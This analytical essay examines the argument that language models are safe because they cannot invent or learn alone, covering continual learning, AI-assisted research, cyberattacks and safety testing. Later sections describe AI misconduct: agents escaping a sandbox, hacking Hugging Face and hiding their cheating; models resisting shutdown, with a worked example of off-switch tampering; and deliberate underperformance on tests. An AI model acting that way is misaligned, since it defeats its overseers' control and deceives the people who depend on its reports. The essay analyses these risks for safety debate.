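Dupoux and colleagues think that current AI lacks a component that would let it manage its own learning. Once a model is in use, they write, it learns "essentially *nothing*", and if it doesn't suit its surroundings, experts have to build a new one. They don't think a larger training set would solve this, because the world keeps changing and producing cases that no training set contained.

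One proposal divides learning into two systems and adds a third to control them. System A learns by observation. For example, six-month-old babies can tell monkey faces apart as well as human ones, but by nine months they have specialised in human faces and become somewhat worse at telling monkey faces apart. Next-token prediction is also learning by observation. It works well with huge amounts of data, but a system that only observes cannot choose what to observe next, and it has trouble telling causes from coincidences.

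System B learns by acting and seeing what happens. Babies, for example, start walking by rolling, crawling, standing up and falling over until something works, not by copying adults. Reinforcement learning is AI's version of this, though it usually takes a great many attempts and needs a clear reward.

System B can use System A's predictions to simulate actions before taking them, and System B's actions give System A more informative data. A baby who keeps dropping a spoon from a high chair is using both systems.

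System M, the controller, monitors signals such as surprise, uncertainty and pain, but doesn't process images or movements itself. It uses these signals to determine what to attend to, whether to explore or stick with what works, and when to replay a memory. For example, a child who has failed several times to open a box might stop trying and watch somebody else do it. In today's AI, according to the paper, "System M is implemented through humans", meaning researchers, engineers and students. That is a fair description of language model development, since engineers decide beforehand when pretraining (observation) ends and reinforcement learning (action) begins.

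Children learn a great deal from other people, but they give more weight to teachers who have proved reliable. A language model also depends on people to teach it, but it has less say in which lessons to accept because its developers make that judgement when they select its training text.

The researchers propose building a System M by imitating evolution. In an inner loop, a simulated learner lives a whole life, with Systems A and B learning under a fixed System M. An outer loop then scores that life and adjusts the design that the next learner starts with. Because each life gives the outer loop only one data point, the method could need millions of lives with millions of experiences in each, or at least a trillion experiences in total. People would still write the score that sets the learner's ultimate goals and build the simulated worlds where it practices.

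The paper concludes that fully autonomous learners with a broad scope, which it warns would be harder to control, are "probably decades away". This is an expert judgement with no trend or calculation behind it. A system could also fall well short of full autonomy and broad scope and still learn many skills with little help. The estimate depends partly on how hard simulated evolution would be, but developers might build part of a System M more easily from language models that can already plan experiments and judge the results.

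A model such as GPT-6 Astra can learn during a single game, but deployed models mostly lack lasting learning, and their weights retain essentially nothing new.

### Catastrophic forgetting

The aim of continual learning is for a model to retain what it learns, and the main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, explains that training on a new task can disturb the parts of a network that supported earlier tasks, sharply reducing performance on those tasks.

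A model with only two weights is enough to show how this happens. Suppose that its output is

*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂

and that both weights start at 0. The first task is to answer 2 when both inputs are 1, and training moves both weights to 1. The second task is to answer 3 when *x*₁ is 1 and *x*₂ is 0. The second weight has no effect on that answer, so training raises *w*₁ to 3 and leaves *w*₂ at 1. The model now gets the second task right but answers 4 on the first.

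Weights of 3 and −1 would get both tasks right. Training on the second task alone can't find them, because nothing in that task depends on *w*₂, but it can if the developer mixes in the old example. Researchers call this replay, and it resembles how animals reactivate recent experiences during rest and sleep.

Other methods penalise changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks, or set aside separate weights for each task. All of them have to balance keeping old abilities (stability) against gaining new ones (plasticity). A model with frozen weights is perfectly stable but has no plasticity.

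Some forgetting is milder than it looks. Hou and colleagues describe a study in which part of a model's drop in performance on an old task was recoverable, because the model still had the knowledge and had only stopped applying it properly.

### Notes, further pretraining and online reinforcement learning

A developer who wants a model's learning to last can have the system keep notes, pretrain the model further on newer text, or train it by reinforcement learning while people use it. Experiments from 2026 tested all three, mostly on small models.

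*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight methods on Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. In one experiment, the model learned to use software tools, then to answer financial questions, then biology questions, with 500 examples of each. One method, GEPA, rewrites the model's instructions based on its mistakes and leaves its weights unchanged. It improved the financial results by almost 40%, but nearly all of that gain disappeared during the biology stage because the new instructions suited biology and no longer helped with finance. Since the weights had not changed, putting the old instructions back would presumably have restored the score.

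Only a form of self-distillation, which changes the weights but keeps pulling the model towards its own earlier answers, finished at or above its starting level in all three subjects. That pull was a disadvantage when the facts changed. The researchers took monthly copies of Wikipedia from November 2025 to February 2026, taught the model facts that had changed between copies, and also tested it on facts that had stayed the same. On a scale from 0 to 1, self-distillation's score on the unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. GEPA scored highest on the changed facts, at 0.24, while its score on the unchanged ones fell from 0.32 to 0.26.

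Reinforcement learning handled the changed facts better than the other methods that alter weights. It gained 1.6 points on average, and 6.2 in its best month, without a matching loss on the unchanged facts. But it made the model worse at predicting from a company's annual report whether the company's shares would rise over the next 30 days. Share prices depend on so much else that training often rewards bad predictions and fails to reward good ones.

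Further pretraining worked better than research on forgetting would suggest. Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, trained six open models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on web pages crawled after each model's original training data ended. On questions drawn from daily news, five of the six models improved on events after the original cutoff, and five improved on events before it. No model's average score on 13 general tests changed by more than 0.01.

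The likely reason is that the new web collections overlapped heavily with earlier ones. Only about 30% to 40% of their addresses had never appeared before, so the models got a lot of unplanned replay. The update also took little training. The better-filtered collection of 6 billion tokens, about a 700th of what the OLMo 2 models had originally trained on, worked as well as a broader one of 40 billion.

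Many individual answers changed in ways that the averages don't show. LLaMA-3.1-8B went from wrong to right on 8.2% of all the true-or-false questions about earlier events, and from right to wrong on 8.5%. Some of this is luck, since a model that guesses afresh each time will, on average, go from right to wrong on a quarter of such questions. Still, a developer who looked only at the net change of −0.3 points would miss any real losses.

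Online reinforcement learning comes closest to what the cook does. In *CLaaS*, Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (June 2026) described a system that trains a model while it is in use. They gave Qwen3-8B a set of rules and used a second model to try to talk it into breaking them. The second model adapted as Qwen3-8B improved. Qwen3-8B got one try at each of 100 scenarios as they came up. The system stored these tries, used them to train a small add-on to the weights in the background, and put the updated version straight into use.

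The defender followed the rules 27.2% of the time without any learning and 24.1% of the time with examples of earlier scenarios in its prompt. The best of three reinforcement learning methods raised this to 75.2%, with about half as much forgetting of earlier scenarios (4.2 points compared with 8.9). Reusing stored attempts was important, but training became unstable when the system kept them for too long.

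That is a large effect from 100 scenarios, but the comparison favors the winning method. The small model did slightly worse with examples in its prompt than without them, so it was evidently bad at using them. A stronger model might learn much more from the same prompt. Rule-following also has a reliable automatic check, unlike predicting share prices.

People did different work in each case.

| Method | What changes | When it changes | What people supplied |
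|---|---|---|---|
| Notes and instructions | Text in the prompt | After a batch of tasks | Tasks, scoring and the routine for revising the text |
| Further pretraining | The weights | When a developer starts a run | Text filter, training settings and the decision to train |
| Online reinforcement learning | A small add-on to the weights | Whenever enough new tries have accumulated | Scenarios, automatic check and training settings |

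Online reinforcement learning therefore automates the decision about when to learn, though people still decide what counts as success. Models' need for help with when to learn is what most clearly separates them from people. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis said that Google was also exploring whether models can "continue to learn out in the wild" after training, according to Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (2026).

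### Whether written notes count as learning

If notes count as learning, many systems in use already learn from experience. Hou and colleagues count them, arguing that continual learning now includes changes to an agent's stored memories, reusable skills and working rules, all of which are outside the weights. Dupoux and colleagues are stricter, and treat prompting as something users do to adapt a model that has stopped learning.

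Part of this disagreement is about what "the model" means. An agent can improve while the weights of its language model stay fixed, much as a person with a poor memory can improve by keeping notes.

For premise 2, who writes the notes matters more than where the system stores them. A user's instructions count as human help. But if the agent writes the notes from its own experience and then does better on tasks whose answers the notes don't contain, it has learned something without a teacher.

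*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* describes a modest example of learning through notes. Agents had to complete chains of actions in a copy of Gmail, such as creating a label, renaming it, and applying the renamed label to a particular email. A model with 32 billion parameters completed 32.4% of the three-step chains, and 46.5% when it could build up a file of advice from earlier attempts. Success on ten-step chains was close to zero with or without the file.

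Notes have limits that weights don't. They work best for knowledge that fits into words. In the share price experiment, the instructions GEPA produced were generic advice about analysing companies, and the model's predictions for later years got worse. A long file also takes up room in the prompt every time, so something has to pick out the relevant parts. A model that often makes mistakes in long multiplication needs practice or a calculator, because a note telling it to be careful won't help much.

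### Training a model to choose experiments

Improving a language model takes a lot of human judgement about which experiments are worth running. Lin, Wang and colleagues trained a model to make that judgement in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (October 2026). Their model, Qwen3.8-27B, proposes a change to how a small language model learns, such as a different architecture or training objective. A second model writes the code, and the small model then trains from scratch. The proposal succeeds if the small model predicts text better than one trained by the standard recipe.

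Rewarding the proposer based on real experimental results would cost too much. The researchers calculate that a typical course of reinforcement learning would need 25,600 proposals. Testing one on a model with 486 million parameters takes about 45 hours on a modern AI chip, so the total would be 1,152,000 chip-hours, or more than $16 million. Instead, they based the reward on predictions from another language model, which read the records of 100 real experiments and estimated how well each new proposal would do.

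The proposer could learn to make proposals that get good predictions but not good results. To prevent this, the researchers periodically ran the proposals with the best predictions and added the actual results to the records. When they left this step out, the predictor's rankings eventually became worse than random.

On tasks that were not part of training, the proposer improved ordinary language models by an average of 0.017 bits per byte, a measure of prediction error. Before training, its suggestions had made them worse by 0.008. GPT-6-sol, an OpenAI model, improved them by 0.007, or 0.006 when it could read 300 experimental records. But the proposer won only 52% of direct comparisons with GPT-6-sol using the records, and 39% of its proposals made the models worse, compared with 30% of GPT-6-sol's. The proposer's average was higher because its successful proposals produced larger gains.

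People chose the tasks, prepared the first experiments and wrote the reward rules, which included a bonus for unusual ideas and a penalty for repetition. The model improved other, much smaller models rather than itself. But it got better at a part of research that people usually take years to learn, mainly by practising against another model's predictions.

### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

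Some researchers see AI's growing role in AI research as the start of a feedback loop, possibly a runaway one. Others think it is more like the change from paper to spreadsheets, according to *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from CSET at Georgetown University. The leading AI companies have published several relevant figures, but these measure different things.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development, though some components were becoming automated with people still involved. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and Google DeepMind's internal index of AI capabilities had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above that trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and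 organisational investment. According to the forecasting company FutureSearch, Argon's model card lists Google's warning thresholds for both automating and accelerating this research as not reached.

The 88% is about whether anyone has to guide the work, so it is compatible with Google's statement that AI generates 75% of its new code. AI can write every line of a change that a person has asked for and corrected along the way.

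More code doesn't have to mean much faster research either. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, though it also says that AI which designs its own successor without people is "not there yet". Suppose that writing code takes up 30% of a research project, and the rest goes on choosing experiments, waiting for training runs and interpreting the results. If AI makes the coding eight times as fast, the project takes

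0.7 + 0.3/8 ≈ 0.74

of the original time, so research goes about 1.36 times as fast. Even instant coding would only raise this to 1.43. Larger gains would have to come from the other 70%, which is why work such as Lin's on choosing experiments is worth watching.

In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief of Google DeepMind, said that a major factor in the lab's recent gains was recursive self-improvement, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article explains the term as AI systems helping scientists to design, train, debug and enhance their successors. Scientists can still be involved at every stage under that definition, so his statement is compatible with the 88%, although it sounds different from the October report.

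The article's account is harder to reconcile with the finding of no significant speed-up, but both could be true. We can't tell from a steady trend what would have happened without AI. If each new improvement takes twice as much research effort as the last, a lab whose tools double its output will only keep pace, even though the tools are a major factor. The article also links self-improvement to a faster release schedule, and a company can release models more often without their abilities growing any faster. The explanations still conflict somewhat, because the October explanation for Argon's high score was computing power and organisation.

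The October report is better evidence about speed because it compares progress with an earlier trend, whereas someone in an interview can call something a major factor without saying how large its effect is. A company could learn more by giving similar projects to teams with and without AI tools and comparing how long they take.

For premise 2, the 88% is the more useful figure because it concerns human help directly. It implies that about 12% of code changes needed no steering or contribution from a person. But a code change is a small unit of work, and a lab could automate nearly all of its code changes while people still chose the research questions and judged the answers. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that the company is working to build a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Axios. Such a system would have to choose questions and judge answers itself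 over a whole project.

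## Whether a system must invent or learn alone to be dangerous

Even if language models could not invent anything or learn a skill without extensive human help, concluding that they are safe would still require premise 4 of the inability argument, that a system without these abilities cannot threaten humanity. A nuclear missile has neither ability, yet it is dangerous because of what people can do with it. So premise 4 isn't true of machines in general, and anyone who holds it needs a reason specific to language models.

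### From instructions to safety

The University of Bath's press release offers a reason. It says that models have no potential to master new skills without explicit instruction, and so remain "inherently controllable, predictable and safe". Spelled out, the inference seems to be this:

1. A language model cannot master a new skill unless someone instructs it.
2. People therefore decide what it does, which makes it controllable.
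3. A controllable model does nothing that people don't expect, which makes it predictable.
4. A predictable model is safe.

Tayyar Madabushi supports step 3 in the same text. He says the study shows that nobody needs to worry that a model will act by itself in ways that are "completely unexpected, innovative and potentially dangerous". The press release concludes that people can keep deploying the models "without safety concerns, though the technology can still be misused".

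Even if the Bath experiments had established step 1 for every later model, each of the other steps would have a gap. Step 2 doesn't specify who controls the model. A model that does exactly what its user asks is controllable by that user, who may be a fraudster, so step 2 shows at most that a model won't initiate harm by itself. The press release mentions fraud and fake news, but it treats misuse as separate from safety and gives no reason to expect misuse to stay on that scale.

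An instruction usually names a result and leaves the method open, which step 3 doesn't take into account. The programmers of a strong chess program know it will try to win, but they can't predict its moves. (If they could, they would play as well as it does.) The press release also advises users that relying on a model for complex tasks without spelling out what they want is probably a mistake. That is sensible advice, but it is hard to reconcile with step 3, because a model is unpredictable to the extent that it can misread instructions.

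As for step 4, a model that reliably carries out a familiar kind of attack is highly predictable, but this does not reduce the harm to its victims.

Gurevych's statement in the press release is narrower. She denies that the results mean AI is no threat at all, and says that "we can control the learning process of LLMs very well after all". But controlling what a model learns does not necessarily mean controlling what it does afterwards. TU Darmstadt's notice about the study includes her statement and leaves out the claim that the models are inherently safe.

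Premise 2 is a weak basis for safety for the same reason. It is about how a model gets a skill, but the danger depends on which skills the model has. A model that engineers spent a year training to find software flaws can find them just as well as if it had taught itself. If models need teachers, developers could at least refuse to teach them dangerous skills. But many skills that customers pay for, such as programming, also have harmful uses.

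### Known attacks at higher speed

Recent cyberattacks show how much harm a system can do with well-known methods. On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers used harnesses that security testers had built to check their clients' defences, along with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. Attackers reportedly used one of these harnesses to compromise the European Commission in October.

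The NCSC found that none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new, and that the tools gave them nothing a typical attacker couldn't already get. The agents were better because they worked faster, searched exhaustively, learned from their failures immediately and cost little. Three weeks earlier, the agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, had also said the risk was growing "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us" but because attackers could now find and exploit long-tolerated flaws on a huge scale (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

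Scale can greatly increase harm even when nobody invents anything. Suppose a country has 100,000 organisations, and 1% of them have left an old password or key exposed. A criminal who can examine 50 organisations a month by hand will get into about one every two months. If agents can examine all 100,000 in a month, the criminal gets into 1,000, which is 2,000 times the rate by hand.

This evidence is weaker than it looks in one respect, because the NCSC also said that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen, and that the agents are noisy and therefore easy to detect, at least for now. Known methods would achieve little if every organisation followed the advice, but the advice is old and many have never followed it. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argued in September that defenders also have more trouble using AI than attackers do. Martin (2026), in *AI is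 set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, adds that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all reached real-world systems during security evaluations over the summer. Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details.

None of this comes close to an existential catastrophe. Simultaneous attacks on hospitals, payment systems and electricity supplies could kill many people, but the survivors could eventually replace the equipment, restore the data and rebuild. To end humanity's prospects, a cyberattack would have to set off something else, such as a nuclear war, or leave the attackers in lasting control of a society, and the NCSC's report describes neither.

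Someone who defends premise 4 could therefore accept all the cyber evidence and reply that serious harm may not need novelty but existential harm does, because humanity has survived every method of attack known so far. This reply has some merit, but people survived those methods when using them took many skilled workers and a lot of time. Their survival is weaker evidence about what would happen if the same methods took almost no skilled labor or time.

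### When invention creates the danger

In cryptography, invention can be dangerous in itself. Much of the encryption on the internet relies on nobody having a fast way to solve certain mathematical problems. For example, a computer can multiply two 300-digit prime numbers in a fraction of a second, but no publicly known method lets an ordinary computer recover the two primes from the result in any practical length of time.

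On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their tests of unreleased models had exposed weaknesses in some of the cryptographic methods that internet security depends on. Each company made its discoveries independently of the other. Nobody introduced these weaknesses by mistake when writing software, because they come from the mathematics behind the methods and are as old as the methods themselves. The companies said the findings were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics. They haven't disclosed which systems are affected or how the attacks work.

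Defenders can do less here than in the NCSC's cases. An organisation that changes its passwords and installs every update is safe from most known attacks, but it would still be using the weak mathematics, because good practice meant following the standard. It has to move to a new standard, which takes time. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. A new standard also protects only new messages, so anyone who recorded old ones could read them if the method became known.

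The inability argument is right that invention matters, because a model that could only apply known methods would not have created this problem. The damage was limited in this case because the people who found the weaknesses wanted to fix them and told the US government, and because a replacement already existed. The companies have restricted access to the findings, but they point out that laboratories outside the United States are also doing research. Two American laboratories had reached such results separately, so another group may do the same and not tell anyone.

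Broken encryption would make theft, spying and sabotage easier, but it too could cause an existential catastrophe only through some further event.

### What each route to catastrophe requires

When someone misuses a model, that person supplies the harmful aim and often much of the plan, so the model doesn't have to learn by itself. It may not have to invent anything either. To help someone make a pathogen, a model might only need to explain known laboratory work that the person could not otherwise have followed. That could be enough for a global catastrophe. Causing extinction would be harder, because no known disease has come close to killing everyone. An attacker would probably need a pathogen worse than any known one, which a person or a machine would have to invent.

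A permanent dictatorship would be an existential catastrophe, and it seems to need no invention. Secret police have read people's letters for centuries, but they couldn't read all of them. Suppose 50 million people each send 40 messages a day. At 5,000 messages per censor per day, reading all 2 billion would take 400,000 censors, whom the government would have to pay and trust. If a message averages 50 tokens and a cheap model costs 10 cents per million tokens, a computer can read them all for $10,000 a day. The government would still need police to act on what it found, and surveillance alone doesn't make a regime permanent. But reading every message would remove one of the things that has limited dictatorships so far.

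Loss of control requires more of the system, which has to escape from people who will try to stop it and then stay out of their reach. That takes planning, work over long periods, access to computing power and some ability to hide. The system also has to adapt, because its opponents would respond and a fixed set of tricks would probably fail eventually. Lasting changes to its weights would help, but learning within a task might be enough. GPT-6 Astra can already work out the rules of an unfamiliar game from its own moves.

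How much a system would have to invent to cause a loss of control depends on the defenders. Known methods are enough where networks are full of old flaws. Against careful defenders with better AI of their own, the system would probably need a method they hadn't thought of.

One version of loss of control does need both abilities, the one in which AI systems improve their successors so quickly that people can no longer understand or correct them. To do this, the systems would have to produce new research results and gain skills nobody had taught them. If premises 1 and 2 were true, current models could not do this. That would be a significant reassurance, because many people who worry about AI worry most about this version.

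The third route is a gradual handover of decisions. A company lets an AI system set prices because it does it more cheaply than staff did, a ministry lets one assess benefit claims, and an army lets one select targets because the enemy's system is faster. Each step may be reasonable, but people may eventually become unable to take the decisions back, because nobody remembers how to make them or because anyone who took them back would lose to competitors that still used AI.

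A system can be dangerous if it is just good enough for people to rely on it. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system mistook sunlight on clouds for American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm and reported it as one. The system could not invent or learn, but it was dangerous because of the decisions people might have based on it. In such a role, a machine that learns poorly can be worse than one that learns well, because it keeps applying old patterns after the world has changed.

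Premise 2 offers some protection here, because as long as models need a lot of human help, the people who help them keep some of the relevant skills. Most of those people work for the developers, though, and their skills don't enable a ministry that has dismissed its own experts to correct a model itself. A gradual handover also might not be permanent, since societies have often reformed institutions that seemed impossible to change.

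| Route | Does it need invention? | Does it need independent learning? | What else does it need? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse to kill | Not for a catastrophe, but probably for extinction | No | A person with a harmful aim |
| Misuse to make a dictatorship permanent | No | No | Cheap surveillance and people to enforce the rules |
| Loss of control | More against good defences than poor ones | Some, perhaps only within a task | Planning, persistence and concealment |
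| Loss of control through self-improvement | Yes | Yes | The ability to do AI research |
| Gradual handover | No | No | Enough competence for people to rely on it |

Premise 4 is therefore false as a general statement, though it holds for self-improvement and perhaps for extinction through misuse. The two routes that need neither ability, permanent dictatorship and gradual handover, are slower and leave people more chances to change course, so someone could reasonably think them less likely. Experiments on language models can't settle whether they are, because that is a judgement about politics and institutions.

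### The July 2026 incident

Between May and July 2026, OpenAI tested AI agents in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep them away from other systems. Some of the agents found unexpected ways to communicate and got access to the internet. In July, hundreds of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI realised only afterwards that its agents were responsible. Some of the test tasks were impossible to complete honestly, and some agents cheated and tried to hide it.

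LeCun told Forlini that he has "zero concerns" about this and similar incidents. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he said. He blamed "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes and said that many AI laboratories don't understand cybersecurity. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, likewise said that OpenAI's management was responsible for the incident.

Hinton drew the opposite lesson. He said that the agents were told to work out how to exploit a software flaw, and that they went on to collaborate and to deceive the researchers about what they had done. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, quotes his explanation: "Their main concern is to achieve whatever goal you give them."

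LeCun and Hinton both think the agents were pursuing the task that people had set. LeCun infers that the fault was in the engineering around the agents, while Hinton thinks the problem is that they pursued it so single-mindedly. Which of them is right depends partly on what "asked" means. Nobody asked the agents to attack Hugging Face or to hide their cheating. LeCun's sentence is true only if asking for a result counts as asking for whatever the agents do to get it, and in that sense a careless request can be very dangerous.

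LeCun has a stronger case on containment, because a sandbox with no route to the internet would have prevented the break-in. But according to Ma, OpenAI disclosed in September that its agents had carried out further hacks, some after it had added safeguards. Models from three other companies had also reached real systems during tests that summer. These incidents fit LeCun's view that the laboratories are bad at security. They also make his phrase "totally preventable" less reassuring, because prevention depends on those same laboratories.

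The incident counts against the Bath inference in particular, because the agents had instructions and still did something unexpected and harmful. It is debatable whether their actions were also innovative, but that made no difference to the victim. People did regain control, and the harm was nowhere near existential. The incident is evidence that loss of control can begin without anyone intending it, but much weaker evidence about whether it could become permanent.

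### LeCun's other reasons for not worrying

LeCun expects machines to match people in every domain eventually, so the limits of language models can't be his only reason for being calm about AI risk. According to 박, he gave others in Seoul in October 2026. He said that current AI isn't smart enough to control humanity and that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers. He also said that developing AI is safer than building a jet aircraft, given suitable safety standards, and that a system with superhuman powers can't suddenly appear and take over, because AI advances gradually in many fields.

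The first claim is about the present, so it needs a date. Fine-tuning helps against casual misuse, but anyone who has a model's weights can retrain it to undo this. The NCSC found that attackers were using open models. The comparison with jets depends on the standards. Aircraft became safe largely because investigators studied each crash and manufacturers changed the next design, and nobody would be left to do that after an existential catastrophe.

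Gradual progress can also produce sudden changes in what a system can do, as it did with the arithmetic scores of early models. If a model's success rate per step rises from 80% to 90% to 99%, its chance of completing a 30-step attack rises from 0.1% to 4% to 74%. Someone who watched only for successful attacks would see almost none until the last stage.

LeCun's best-known reason concerns motives. In 2019 he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. In their view, humans have that drive because they evolved as social animals that competed for status and mates. Machines did not evolve that way, so they will not want to dominate, or even to preserve themselves, unless somebody builds in that desire. LeCun also expects designers to make future systems obedient.

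The point about evolution seems right, and it is a good answer to films in which a machine becomes conscious and resents its makers. Intelligence doesn't by itself make anything want power. If so, a system that was brilliant at inventing and learned entirely by itself could still be harmless, so this argument for safety doesn't use premises 1 and 2.

The main reply is that a system can seek power without any drive for it, because power is useful for many other goals. Ma reports Hinton's example of an AI told to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent AI might conclude that the best way is to get rid of people, because they are the source of the carbon dioxide, even though it has nothing against them. Hinton adds that a really smart AI would realise that whoever gave the instruction wanted a better world for people to live in.

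Self-preservation can arise in the same way. Suppose an agent has a ten-hour task and a 5% chance each hour of being switched off. It will finish with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Disabling the switch would raise that to 100%. Training that rewards finished tasks and never penalises tampering would therefore favour agents that disable the switch, even though nobody built in a wish to survive. In 2025, Anthropic reported such behaviour in invented scenarios, where models sometimes broke laws and disobeyed direct orders to avoid being shut down or replaced.

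LeCun could answer that designers should penalise the tampering, and the example does depend on their not having done so. But they would have to think of every harmful shortcut, or else train the system to care about what people intended. Hinton thinks that a more intelligent AI whose main concern was our well-being might make us safer, but that present systems have no such concern. The reply therefore shows that the absence of an evolved drive isn't enough to prevent capable machines from seeking control, though not that they will seek it. The remaining question is whether designers can specify and train goals well enough.

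### Inability arguments in safety assessment

Developers and government testers use inability arguments too, usually about one model and one kind of harm. For a weak model, it is hard to think of a better argument. A chatbot that can't write a working program won't hack into a bank, so an assessor doesn't have to investigate what its user wants or what goals its training has given it.

To support such a conclusion, an assessor needs to establish several things:

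- The harm really requires the ability in question, so that there is no easier way to cause it.
- The test would detect the ability if the model had it.
- The testers tried as hard as a determined attacker would, with good tools, plenty of attempts, extra training and the safeguards switched off.
- The model was not deliberately doing badly.
- There is enough of a margin that better tools or a small update won't close the gap.

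The Bath study used general tests of language and reasoning, and nobody had shown that a model needs to pass them to cause a catastrophe. The press release also extended the study's conclusion to larger models that did not yet exist.

A success shows that a model can do something, but a failure is weak evidence that it can't, mainly because failures may have many causes. The harness may be poor. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games nearly tripled when OpenAI changed two settings without changing the model. The model may also be deliberately performing below its ability, which is harder to dismiss because some of OpenAI's agents tried to hide their cheating.

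Tests can also miss a dangerous ability by chance. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of completing an attack on each attempt. The chance that it fails 12 independent tests in a row is 0.95¹², or 54%. An attacker who runs the same model 100 times has a 99.4% chance of succeeding at least once. To be 95% confident that the chance per attempt is below 1 in 1,000, a tester would need to see about 3,000 attempts without a success. That result would apply only to the harness and prompts they used.

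Even a sound argument that a model is safe because it lacks some ability stops applying when the model changes. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. In April 2026 it reported that a model had for the first time completed a range that simulated a small, weakly defended company. AISI then built harder ranges, the hardest of which, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no planned way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt, while the two later models found unplanned routes and succeeded in every run they completed.

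The fastest of GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successful runs took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). At that price, the 3,000 attempts in the example above would cost about $150,000, which a large developer, a government or some criminals could easily afford.

AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and an error in the setup gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. No security team was watching the network, and real defenders might well have noticed the model. These limits on the result are reasons to doubt that the public version could do the same to a real company. They don't restore the inability argument, because a developer who relies on safeguards and alert defenders has moved from claiming that the model can't do it to claiming that the protections work.

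That change can happen faster than the testers expect. GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September, and AISI published its results on 1 December. A tester who had concluded from Sol's failures that language models could not break into well-defended networks would have been wrong about OpenAI's next leading model. The NCSC responded to the result with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). AISI, which had designed the test, admitted that the speed of progress had surprised it, according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

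## What the limits of current models imply about later systems

Even if language models of any size will never invent anything or learn a skill without a staff of engineers, people could still build advanced AI some other way, and LeCun expects them to. He says in a conversation with Manyika (LeCun and Manyika) that the field still needs "a few conceptual breakthroughs", and he has founded a company to look for them. So he disputes only how and when advanced AI will be built. Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026) quotes him as saying that current methods are "not going to take us to human-level AI for quite a while".

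### Ruling out one route

Some invented numbers show how much the failure of scaling would change. Suppose advanced AI has a 60% chance of arriving within ten years if scaling works and a 20% chance if it doesn't, and that the two cases are equally likely. The total chance is

0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 20% = 40%

Someone who then learns for certain that scaling fails should halve the estimate, to 20%. That is a big change, but lowering the estimate to zero would take a separate argument that no other design will work in time, and experiments on language models can't provide one. Evidence is rarely certain, though. If it only raised the chance that scaling fails from 50% to 90%, the estimate would fall to 24%.

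The 20% could also change. Disappointed investors might take their money out of AI, or they might give more of it to people with other ideas. The second is plausible, since AMI Labs raised over a billion dollars with no product.

The chance of a catastrophe depends on how dangerous each design is, as well as on the chance that advanced AI arrives. Suppose an advanced language model, if scaling produces one, would carry a 10% risk of existential catastrophe. The table shows the total risk over the ten years for different guesses about the alternative.

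| Risk from the other design, if it arrives | Total risk before ruling out scaling | Total risk afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.5% | 1% |
| 10% | 4% | 2% |
| 30% | 6% | 6% |

In the last row, discovering that scaling fails does not reduce the risk. The limits of language models are therefore much more reassuring to people who, like LeCun, think the alternative will be easier to control.

### How forecasts moved

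In June 2025 Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, argued that advanced AI would be delayed because language models don't get better at a job the way a new colleague does, which makes them hard to employ (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025). He compared it to teaching the saxophone by sending each pupil away after one mistake and giving the next pupil written notes on what went wrong. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as well as a person in any white-collar work. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) was still "moderately bearish in the short term". He thought companies would have little reason to train models separately to use a web browser or Excel if a system that learned like a person were close.

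Patel announced on 13 November 2026 that he had changed his mind about how soon superintelligence will arrive. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he writes that earlier in the year he would have put it at least the better part of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030.

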